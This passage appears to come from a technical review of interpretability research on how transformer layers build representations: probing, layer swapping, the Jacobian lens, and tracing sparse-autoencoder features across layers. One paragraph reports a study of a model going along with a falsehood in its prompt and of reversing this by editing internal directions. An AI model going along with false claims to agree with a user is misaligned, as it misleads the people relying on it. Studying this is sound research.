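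The two measures put the tasks in the same order but at different layers. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights fell mainly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that use shallow statistics to get easy examples right. On two of the more semantic tasks, the probes improved gradually across nearly all the layers, which looks more like refinement than a distinct stage.

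The order also held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, then relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing "smoked". A traditional pipeline labels names before roles and doesn't revise them. Tenney and colleagues chose this sentence for its ambiguity, so it doesn't show how often the order breaks.

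Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the results on the 12-layer model and offered another explanation. Some tasks involve words that are far apart, and distant words might need more layers whatever the task. They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last words involved, and computed the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. Within every range, dependencies came earlier than names. But dependencies came later when all their examples had context lengths of nine or more and all the name examples had lengths of three to five. The ranking of two tasks can therefore reverse depending on which sentences are in the test set.

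Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths separately for each task. This number overstates the disorder, since seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, and no fair comparison would give one task only short examples and another only long ones. But the order of some pairs of tasks depended on the mix of lengths even when both tasks had the same mix. In 2022 Niu and colleagues also replied to Tenney and colleagues, arguing that the order depends on how researchers score the layers.

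These replies don't refute the weaker claim that information which takes more context to work out tends to become readable in later layers. Any network that gathers context step by step would probably behave this way, including one that refines a single estimate.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Probes show what a researcher can extract from each layer without changing the sequence of layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) changed that sequence in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran them on text from a corpus of a million tokens. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed by it unchanged. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers, running layer l + 1 before layer l. They repeated this for every layer and every neighbouring pair, without retraining.

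The altered models kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the changes were at the ends of the network. Models with more layers lost less accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading them over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly intact. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one.

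Some algebra shows what a harmless swap implies. Let f and g stand for everything that two neighbouring layers add to the stream. The normal order and the swapped order give

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) and h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

These are nearly equal if f and g each produce almost the same output whether or not the other has already written to the stream. The simplest explanation of a harmless swap is therefore that both layers mostly use what was in the stream before either of them ran. Lad and colleagues similarly suggest that some of the model's operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

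This counts against a strict sequence, in which each layer depends on the one immediately before it. If layer 15 looked up the capital of a country that layer 14 had just written, swapping the two layers would lose the answer. In a strict sequence, such swaps would cause errors almost anywhere in the middle of the network.

The view could still hold if there are only a few broad stages, because most neighbouring layers would then belong to the same stage, where their order might not matter. In that case, swapping neighbouring layers from different stages should do noticeably more harm than swapping neighbours within a stage. Lad and colleagues instead found the middle layers robust in general, and they describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, with more than one stage active at once.

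However, averages over ordinary text may hide exceptions. Few tokens require a two-step lookup, so a swap that broke every such lookup might barely change overall accuracy. The 5% to 28% loss from a single edit could also include many predictions that do depend on the exact order.

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness to ensembling. Residual connections let a network contain many short parallel paths that jointly determine the output, so losing one path changes little. They suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which disables random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Each GPT-2 layer also has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less of the network.

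### Four proposed stages

Despite these results, Lad and colleagues divide the network into four stages, based on where edits did the most damage and on several measurements that change with depth.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join nearby tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention favours the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of the text that may be useful later | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the output |
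| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away features and candidates no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The evidence is most concrete for the first stage. In Pythia-2.8B, for instance, Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that carries information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. The head did not do this for four unrelated tokens.

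To find the neurons behind the last two stages, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a small group of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of such a group. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the network's depth, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues also trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, as we would expect if the model combines the outputs of many neurons to predict a token.

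This method favours late layers because it measures a neuron's effect in the final layer's coordinates. It would miss an early neuron that promotes "Paris" along a direction that later layers translate into those coordinates. The logit lens has the same limitation, so the apparent start of prediction at the midpoint could partly reflect a change in how the model encodes its predictions. The evidence for feature engineering is also indirect, since most of it comes from other researchers' probing and patching experiments on particular kinds of facts.

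The account of the last stage is hard to refute. In some Pythia models, the final layers made the predictions less certain instead of sharpening them. Lad and colleagues reply that suppression neurons can either remove the top token's competitors or reduce confidence in the top token itself. Both effects are plausible, but because the account allows for either, observing one of them doesn't support it. Lad and colleagues call the framework tentative, and their description of the second stage, in which the model builds features iteratively, already includes refinement.

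### How the Jacobian lens works

More recent evidence for stages comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which does not assume that every layer uses the final layer's coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Suppose a researcher changes the state at layer l and position t by a very small vector δ and lets the remaining layers run. The final state at position t′, which can be t itself or any later position, then changes by approximately

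(∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ) · δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. For a state of 2,560 numbers it has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and each entry gives the effect of one number in the middle state on one number in the final state. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,ₜ]

The average runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text. The result is a single fixed matrix for each layer. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

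JLens(hₗ) = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Each token's row of UJₗ is its J-lens vector, the direction that represents that token at layer l.

The champagne prompt shows why the J-lens averages the Jacobian over many passages. In that prompt, strengthening "France" in the middle layers should make the model likelier to say "Paris", because the later layers convert the country into its capital. A Jacobian computed from this prompt alone would therefore label the "France" direction partly as "Paris". Most other passages don't involve naming a capital, so averaged over a thousand of them, strengthening "France" should mainly make the model likelier to say "France" at some point. The J-lens thus ranks the words that a state generally makes the model likelier to say, now or later.

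A lens fitted by regression, such as the tuned lens, answers a different question. To simplify, suppose the final state depends linearly on the state h that we want to read and on the states g at other positions:

h_final = Bh + Cg

In real text, h and g tend to be correlated, so h partly predicts g, which we can write as g ≈ Γh. A regression from h to the final state then gives the matrix B + CΓ, where CΓ is the effect of the part of g that h predicts. The Jacobian holds g fixed, so it gives B alone.

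Real layers are also nonlinear, which makes the methods differ more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that regression captures associations that later layers will compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that computation, so it stays closer to what the state currently contains.

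On a two-step question with the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues read "color", then "Mars", then "red" with the J-lens, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. They also found that the tuned lens's linear part did almost nothing in the first third of the network, so the lens's readings there differed from the logit lens's almost entirely because of the constant bₗ, which is the same for every prompt. This adds to the suspicion that the early guesses Gupta and colleagues reported come from the lens, although their study used different models.

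### Three bands of depth

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens returns mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it often returns abstract concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it switches to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain share a small pool of information.

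In one example, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers gave words such as "fruit" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. The last layers gave "edly", the rest of the word.

The middle-layer readings are not successive estimates of the next token, since "orange" is not an approximation of "edly". But the state may also hold such an estimate. The J-lens averages over the present position and every later one in a passage, so it gives little weight to the immediate next token. The tuned lens is trained on that token's distribution, and it shows a prediction that improves with depth. Each lens brings out the pattern it was built to find, and one vector can contain both patterns. The J-lens readings also cover only a small part of the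 state. In the middle band, the J-lens vectors active at one time explain at most about 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions explain.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same boundaries with several statistics. About a third of the way through the network, the J-lens scores begin to favour a few words strongly, and the top word begins to stay the same from one position to the next more often than it does when they shuffle the positions. The top reading almost never matches the model's next token in most early layers. The match rate climbs slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers. The similarities among J-lens vectors also change less within each band than between bands, although sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

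These statistics all come from the matrices Jₗ, so they are not independent. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors occupy only a small subspace, so the lens would miss most of a state's content even if the state were full of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the first third of the layers may be a fault of the lens.

In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 on. But at layer 4, it ranked words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens, where the model certainly has the information. Words with more meanings ranked lower. For example, "flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts. The J-lens can therefore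 return noise because the model has not yet resolved which sense applies.

In one test for the first boundary, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked without the lens. They replaced a country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer they measured how far the resulting state lay along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state. In the early layers it moved smoothly as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the pure-B state until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to the pure-A state.

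This is better evidence that something changes at that depth, at least for country names, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers hold no concepts. When the input was a single country rather than a blend, the country's name appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers, well before the supposed start of the workspace. The early layers may respond to a blend in proportion to its parts because the computation does not yet require selecting one of them.

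### Replications on open models

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft and asked him for a public review. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used 25 passages to fit a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They found bands of similar J-lens vectors, but the bands were less clean. The middle band looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in total.

The lens worked on their multilingual and misspelling tests and had moderate success detecting concepts they had told the model to think about. Their experiments on arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, possibly because of mistakes in their set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude. Their attempt to redirect two-step facts gave ambiguous results. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in some shared space that the J-lens can partly read. He is less convinced by the finer claims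 about that space's structure, including the depth bands.

The proposed divisions do not match well either. Lad and colleagues place a major transition at about the midpoint, where the model begins to turn features into predictions, but Anthropic's middle band runs from 38% to 92% of depth without a break there. The two match better near the end of the network, where both include a change at around 90%. The studies used very different models, so their boundaries need not match exactly. But if the stages were as universal as Lad and colleagues suggest, we would expect more agreement about the middle.

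Smaller replications support the J-lens method more than they support the bands of layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested a single prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on the 34-layer base version of Gemma-3-4B. "Spiders" first appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. Later readings were "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. On a larger set of questions, Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens made answers readable a layer or two earlier than the logit lens.

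Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied the J-lens to Minerva-7B, a 32-layer model trained mainly on Italian and English. In 25 cases where the model had gone along with a falsehood in the prompt, removing the J-lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer 11 times, while removing a random direction never did. But they report that removing the word's plain unembedding direction also worked, so the result gives no particular reason to prefer the J-lens. They made these edits in layers 19 to 29, which they take to be the workspace band. This band starts about 60% of the way through the model, much later than in Sonnet 4.5.

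The J-lens failed most clearly in a blog post by a self-described beginner, who compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. These models have 124 million and 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token across 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, with a rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

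Much of this agrees with Anthropic's findings. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to its purpose. A lens also gets a higher beginner's score for ranking common tokens highly, whatever the state contains. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction had less to improve.

The beginner first fitted the lens on 30 passages, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. This may have hurt the J-lens, but it is probably not the main reason it lost. Raising the number to 150 barely changed the result, and in Sonnet 4.5 ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from 8,320 to 408, although the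 J-lens still lost everywhere.

A second test is harder to dismiss. The J-lens's average includes later positions to capture what the model might say later, but in both models it was also worse at predicting each of the following five tokens. Still, predicting exact words is different from finding an unspoken concept, and none of the tests used questions with a known intermediate step. The J-lens may be a poor choice for models this small. The post did not test the separate question of whether their layers fall into stages.

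## The view that one concept can be traced from layer to layer

Refinement and ordered stages both describe the model's whole state, but some researchers follow a single concept instead. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every layer, pick one feature, look for its counterpart in the next layer's SAE, and repeat. This produces a feature lineage, a chain of features that they interpret as one concept persisting or changing across layers. On the champagne prompt, a lineage might start at a feature for French wine and end ten layers later at one for France.

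If a concept could be validly traced from layer to layer, that would support claim (b), that the readings at successive layers are the same concept. But each layer's dictionary is learned separately, so researchers have to link the entries across layers themselves.

### Matching features by direction

An SAE feature has an encoder, which computes how active the feature is on a given input, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstructed state when it is active. The usual matching rule compares decoder directions. If f is the direction of one feature and d₁, d₂, … are the directions in the other layer's dictionary, all of length one, then the match is the feature with the highest cosine similarity:

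match(f) = argmaxₖ f · dₖ

This rule needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. It assumes that neighbouring layers store a concept along nearly the same direction, which is plausible because the residual stream is a running sum. The assumption is less plausible for layers that are farther apart, so researchers usually match adjacent layers and join the matches into a chain.

An earlier version of the method gave every feature exactly one partner. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, supposed that two layers hold much the same features in a different order. They searched for the reordering P that brings the two dictionaries closest together:

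P = argmin Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_P(i)‖²

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i at one layer, and d′_P(i) is the direction of its partner at the other. State vectors grow longer with depth, so each direction is first rescaled by the threshold its feature must exceed to become active.

Balagansky and colleagues checked the matches on Gemma 2 by giving a language model the automatically written descriptions of matched features and asking whether the meanings were the same, possibly the same or different. Pairs with closer directions were more likely to be labeled "same". Almost no pairs in the first layers got that label, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer. They attribute this mainly to the SAEs for the early layers, which vary widely in how many features they activate at once. Early features may also have several meanings, which a single description would not capture.

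A one-to-one rule has to match every feature, even one with no real counterpart in the other layer. The highest-cosine rule lets several features share a match, but it also gives every feature one. A match is therefore of little use without its similarity score.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used these scores in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* to infer where a feature came from. For a feature in the residual stream after some layer, they found the best match in the residual stream before that layer and in SAEs trained on the layer's attention and MLP outputs.

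| Similarity to the earlier residual stream | Similarity to attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Newborn at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The cutoff between high and low varies by layer. Repeating the procedure from a chosen feature produces a flow graph, which is a lineage with the attention and MLP matches attached.

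Other methods use text as well as weights. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) describe each feature by the collection of states on which it is active, weighted by how active it is. The distance between two features is the amount of movement needed to turn one collection into the other. They report strong matching across many layers. The method still selects the nearest candidate, even if it is far away.

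### Tests on Gemma 2 2B

If similar directions mark related features, a feature and its match should tend to be active together. Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each sample. For every feature active on those tokens, they recorded which of its matches were also active, and grouped the features accordingly.

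The similarity scores usually differed between groups in the expected way. For example, in every dataset and layer tested, features whose only active match was in the MLP output had different attention scores from those with active matches in both the MLP and attention outputs. But a statistically significant difference between groups does not show how often individual matches are correct.

In Gemma 2 2B, the largest group consisted of features with no active match. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features activate sporadically or that the matching went wrong. Either way, the feature was active on a token where its supposed ancestors were not, so the lineage cannot explain why it was active. The same feature could also fall into different groups in different contexts, which makes it hard to give a feature a fixed label such as "newborn". The groups were more even in size with SAEs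 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Laptev and colleagues then tested whether removing a matched predecessor switches off its descendant. They examined about 13,000 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18 across 35 texts. To remove a predecessor, they subtracted its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the state at that token. They counted the removal as a success if the descendant's activation fell to zero. For comparison, they removed one of the five most similar candidates, chosen at random.

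The best match did much better than the random choice when the predecessor was in the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart, so the exact advantage is hard to state. They conclude that the highest cosine similarity identifies a causal link.

Part of this success follows from arithmetic. Suppose a researcher subtracts αv from the state before a layer. The layer adds its output to that state, so the state after the layer also loses αv unless the layer's output changes to compensate. A feature there whose direction is close to v will weaken even if the layer does nothing with the concept. The best match is by definition the feature whose direction is closest to the descendant's, so we would expect removing it to work better than removing the third or fourth best. The experiment does support the claim that features can carry over from one layer to the next,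 but it is much weaker evidence that the cosine rule can find the ancestor of a concept that has changed.

The failures are harder to dismiss. When a feature had active matches in more than one place, Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. In many cases, even with no active match left, the feature was as likely to stay active as to switch off. A feature that stayed active must have had a source that the flow graph missed, such as information that attention brought from another token. The success rates also exclude features that had no active match to begin with.

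Flow graphs can still be useful for steering, which means changing a model's internal state to influence what it writes. When Laptev and colleagues tried to stop the model from writing about physics, removing related features across several layers worked better than removing only the starting features. The features don't need to be one concept for this to work, since it is probably enough that they are all about physics.

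### How errors build up along a chain

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a lineage that runs from the first layer to the last needs 25 matches. Suppose, for illustration, that each match is right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole chain is right is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

or 28%. For a 90% chance, each match would have to be right 99.6% of the time.

Real errors are probably not independent, because some features will be hard to match at every layer. If all the errors were in the same 5% of chains, the other 95% would be entirely right. But 25 matches with a 5% error rate produce an average of 1.25 errors per chain, so if the errors were spread evenly enough, every chain would contain at least one. The accuracy of single matches is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of whole chains, and researchers need to check the ends of a chain directly.

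A chain of features matched from layer to layer can drift even if every match is correct. If each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the next, and the changes of direction are unrelated to one another, the expected similarity between the first feature and the one 25 steps later is 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07. Those two features would be nearly orthogonal, although every step looked like a close match.

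One lineage from Laptev and colleagues shows both the method's appeal and this weakness. They started from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model and worked backward. From layer 16 down to layer 8, nearly every match has a description that mentions particle physics or its particles, which is quite convincing. At layer 7, the best match in the earlier residual stream is a feature for dark matter experiments, with a cosine similarity of only 0.3. By layer 0, the lineage has reached a feature for "neglect or care in familial relationships".

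A cosine of 0.3 is above chance, since the best of 16,000 random directions in a space of this size would reach only about 0.08, but the two directions still share only 9% of their squared length. Laptev and colleagues interpret the step as a transformation, in which an MLP feature about datasets added the idea of measurement to an earlier theme of physics experiments. In a steering experiment, they cut their graphs wherever the similarity to the earlier residual stream fell below 0.5. The same rule would have broken the physics lineage at layer 7 and at layer 17, where the cosine was 0.48.

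Laptev and colleagues also traced a feature for London. Other researchers had found in 2024 that strengthening this feature could make the model write about fashion and design. The flow graph contained fashion features in the first half of the network, and Laptev and colleagues suggest that the London feature inherited its link to fashion from these earlier features. But they knew about the fashion texts before they built the graph, and they do not report how often other city features also trace back to fashion features, so the match could be a coincidence.

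### Building the links into training

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training the dictionaries together. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse network that reads several layers at once. Each feature i gets a single activation αᵢ for the token and a separate direction φᵢ,ₗ for each layer l:

hₗ ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ φᵢ,ₗ

A crosscoder feature can therefore change direction from layer to layer and still count as the same feature. But the method assumes this identity, because it treats every feature as present at all the layers, in proportions that are the same for every prompt. If "France" appeared at layer 12 on one prompt and at layer 18 on another, the crosscoder would need a different feature for each.

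A transcoder is a related network that predicts what an MLP will write from what it reads, so its features describe a step of computation and not a state. The cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, lets a feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the form that Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, used for comparison, the predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

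m̂ₗ = Σₛ Wₛ→ₗ zₛ

where the sum runs over all layers s up to and including l, zₛ holds the feature activations at layer s, and Wₛ→ₗ holds the directions they write at layer l. When several MLPs in a row write the same concept, one feature can account for all of them, which makes the chain shorter.

Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder and called the result a replacement model. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely outputs. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the effect that one unit of s has on the input to t. The researchers held the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run, so these effects are linear and add up.

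Two features can be linked in an attribution graph without having similar directions. A "France" feature can be linked to a "Paris" feature because activating the first increases the input to the second. Attribution graphs are therefore more relevant to claim (c), that the model computes the later reading from the earlier one, than to whether two features represent the same concept.

The replacement model leaves out some of the computation. With attention patterns held fixed, the graph can show that information moved from "champagne" to the final "is", but not why the model attended to "champagne". The transcoder also reproduces the MLP outputs imperfectly. The researchers add the difference back as error nodes, which keep the output correct but have no interpretation. A transcoder could also compute the right output in a different way from the MLP. So an attribution graph is a hypothesis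 about the original model that researchers still need to test by intervening in that model.

Kaneko and colleagues give some idea of how much is lost without such corrections. Inserting ordinary single-layer transcoders at every layer of GPT-2 Large raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11.8%. Their own method raised it by 6.8%.

That method, sparse-to-sparse learning, trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. The network encodes the state at layer t into a few active features and decodes them into a prediction of the state at layer t + 1. It then applies the next layer's encoder to this prediction and compares the result with the features that the real state activates. Training goes from the last layer back to the first, so each layer learns to predict features that are already fixed. The strength of the link from feature i to feature j is

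Mⱼᵢ = eⱼ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j's encoder responds to.

In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links accounted for 54.5% of a feature's total link strength on average, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with their training objective. As a control, they copied each state forward as the prediction of the next one. Across eight models, the copied states explained 32% of the variation in the next layer's feature scores, while sparse-to-sparse learning explained 59%. So the method captures more than the slow change of the residual stream, but that change alone produces a good deal of apparent correspondence. Other studies that report features persisting between layers should include the same comparison.

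Researchers can use the links to follow features over several layers. One feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. Another feature, for speech, split into separate features for what someone said and who said it. But even in the positive-evaluation chain, the strongest link at each step accounted for only 27% to 31% of the total link strength, so drawing the chain as a single line leaves out more than two-thirds of it.

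Kaneko and colleagues also had one language model describe 50 features and their strongest successors, and another judge whether each pair expressed the same concept. The pairs were judged to match in 72% of cases for sparse-to-sparse learning, 48% for an SAE method trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% for random pairs. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The 72% rate is clearly above chance, but if it held at every step and errors were independent, only about 27% of four-step chains would keep the same concept throughout.

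### Features that depend on the random seed

When a feature at layer 12 has no match at layer 13, the model may have dropped the concept, or the SAE at layer 13 may have divided the state differently. Training two SAEs on the same layer helps separate these explanations, because any mismatch must come from the SAEs. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features when only the random seed is changed.

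Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. They counted two features as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs.

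Unstable features had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did little damage to the reconstructed state or to GPT-2's predictions. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

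But together the unstable features occupied much the same subspace, or limited set of directions, from one SAE to the next, so they were not just noise. SAEs can share a subspace but divide it into different features, much as two people can draw axes at different angles on the same flat map without either choice being more correct. In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The real unstable features may arise in the same way, although the example shows only that this is possible.

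Lineages should therefore be most reliable for stable features, and in GPT-2, the features with matches at the next layer were mostly stable. For less stable features, tracing a subspace across layers might make more sense than tracing a single direction.

SAE training also needs much more data to settle on particular features than to reconstruct the state well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. With five million tokens, the reconstruction was fairly close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features had a strict match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

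The most striking evidence against persistent features comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, an 18-layer model that reads the gene activity of single cells instead of text. Only 2% to 3% of SAE features had a match at the next layer. Of the 4,608 features at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, ten had a match at layer 8, and none had a match past layer 11. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer.

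Nonetheless, between 97% and 99.8% of the features were active together with at least one feature five or six layers away more than eight times as often as chance would predict. This threshold is easy to meet, because each feature could be paired with thousands of others. The paired features also need not represent the same concept. One of the strongest links was between a feature for regulating mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, and one for autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their parts. These are different concepts, but mTORC1 is known to regulate autophagy, so the link may reflect biology that the model has learned.

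The low match rate may not reflect Geneformer itself. Kendiukhov trained each SAE on one million positions, with five passes over the data. With about that much training, Ghosh and colleagues found only 2% strict matches within a single layer. The models and matching rules differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But without a second SAE trained on the same layer of Geneformer, we cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from the layers and how much from the SAEs.

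*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that SAEs find something real. Peng and colleagues argue that larger SAEs recover more of the same basic features, beginning with the most common. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. If middle layers behave in the same way, the instability of SAEs should have little effect on tracing common concepts from layer to layer. Even then, two similar features at different layers might not do the same job.

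### Direction, firing pattern and effect

Researchers could call two features the same concept because they have similar directions, because they are active on the same inputs, or because removing either one changes the output in the same way. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can match perfectly on one of the first two criteria and not at all on the other. Two features can have identical directions and never be active together, for example if an SAE used one feature for France in texts about wine and another for France in texts about football. Two features can also be active on exactly the same inputs, in the same proportions, and have perpendicular directions. For example, a feature that writes "France" and one that writes "alcohol" might both respond to champagne.

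Effect is related to the other two. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map J from the state to the output, then

effect similarity = ρ · cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the features' directions and ρ measures how closely their firing patterns agree, from 0 to 1. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the effects can never be more similar than the firing patterns, however closely the directions agree. But perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the later layers turn both into the same output. Real layers are not linear, and for them Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar limit for small changes, with a firing measure that gives more weight to inputs where the features affect the output more.

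They also show that correspondence can be lopsided. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, they compared two SAEs, each with a feature that responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method divides each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE. It assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's activity. The first feature is nearly a part of the second, and treating the two as a match would hide this.

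Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li trained SAEs on the same layer from different seeds, matched their features one to one by direction, and removed each feature and its match in separate runs. A pair passed if

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where δ is the change in the model's output from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, with both squared lengths summed over all the test images. Depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, 12%, 41% or 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs did.

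Matching by direction finds features with the same effect far more often than chance, but it also produces many false matches. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosine between their directions was above 0.7 for both the decoder and the encoder.

Some algebra shows why 0.7 is too lenient. Li also compares what the two features add to the state at the layer itself. The relative squared difference is

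1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ again measures the agreement of their firing patterns, and r is the strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. For given c and ρ, this is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². To get it down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 therefore cannot make nearly the same contribution, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. When Li fitted a rule to predict from directions alone which pairs would pass, the cutoff for the decoder cosine came out at 0.96.

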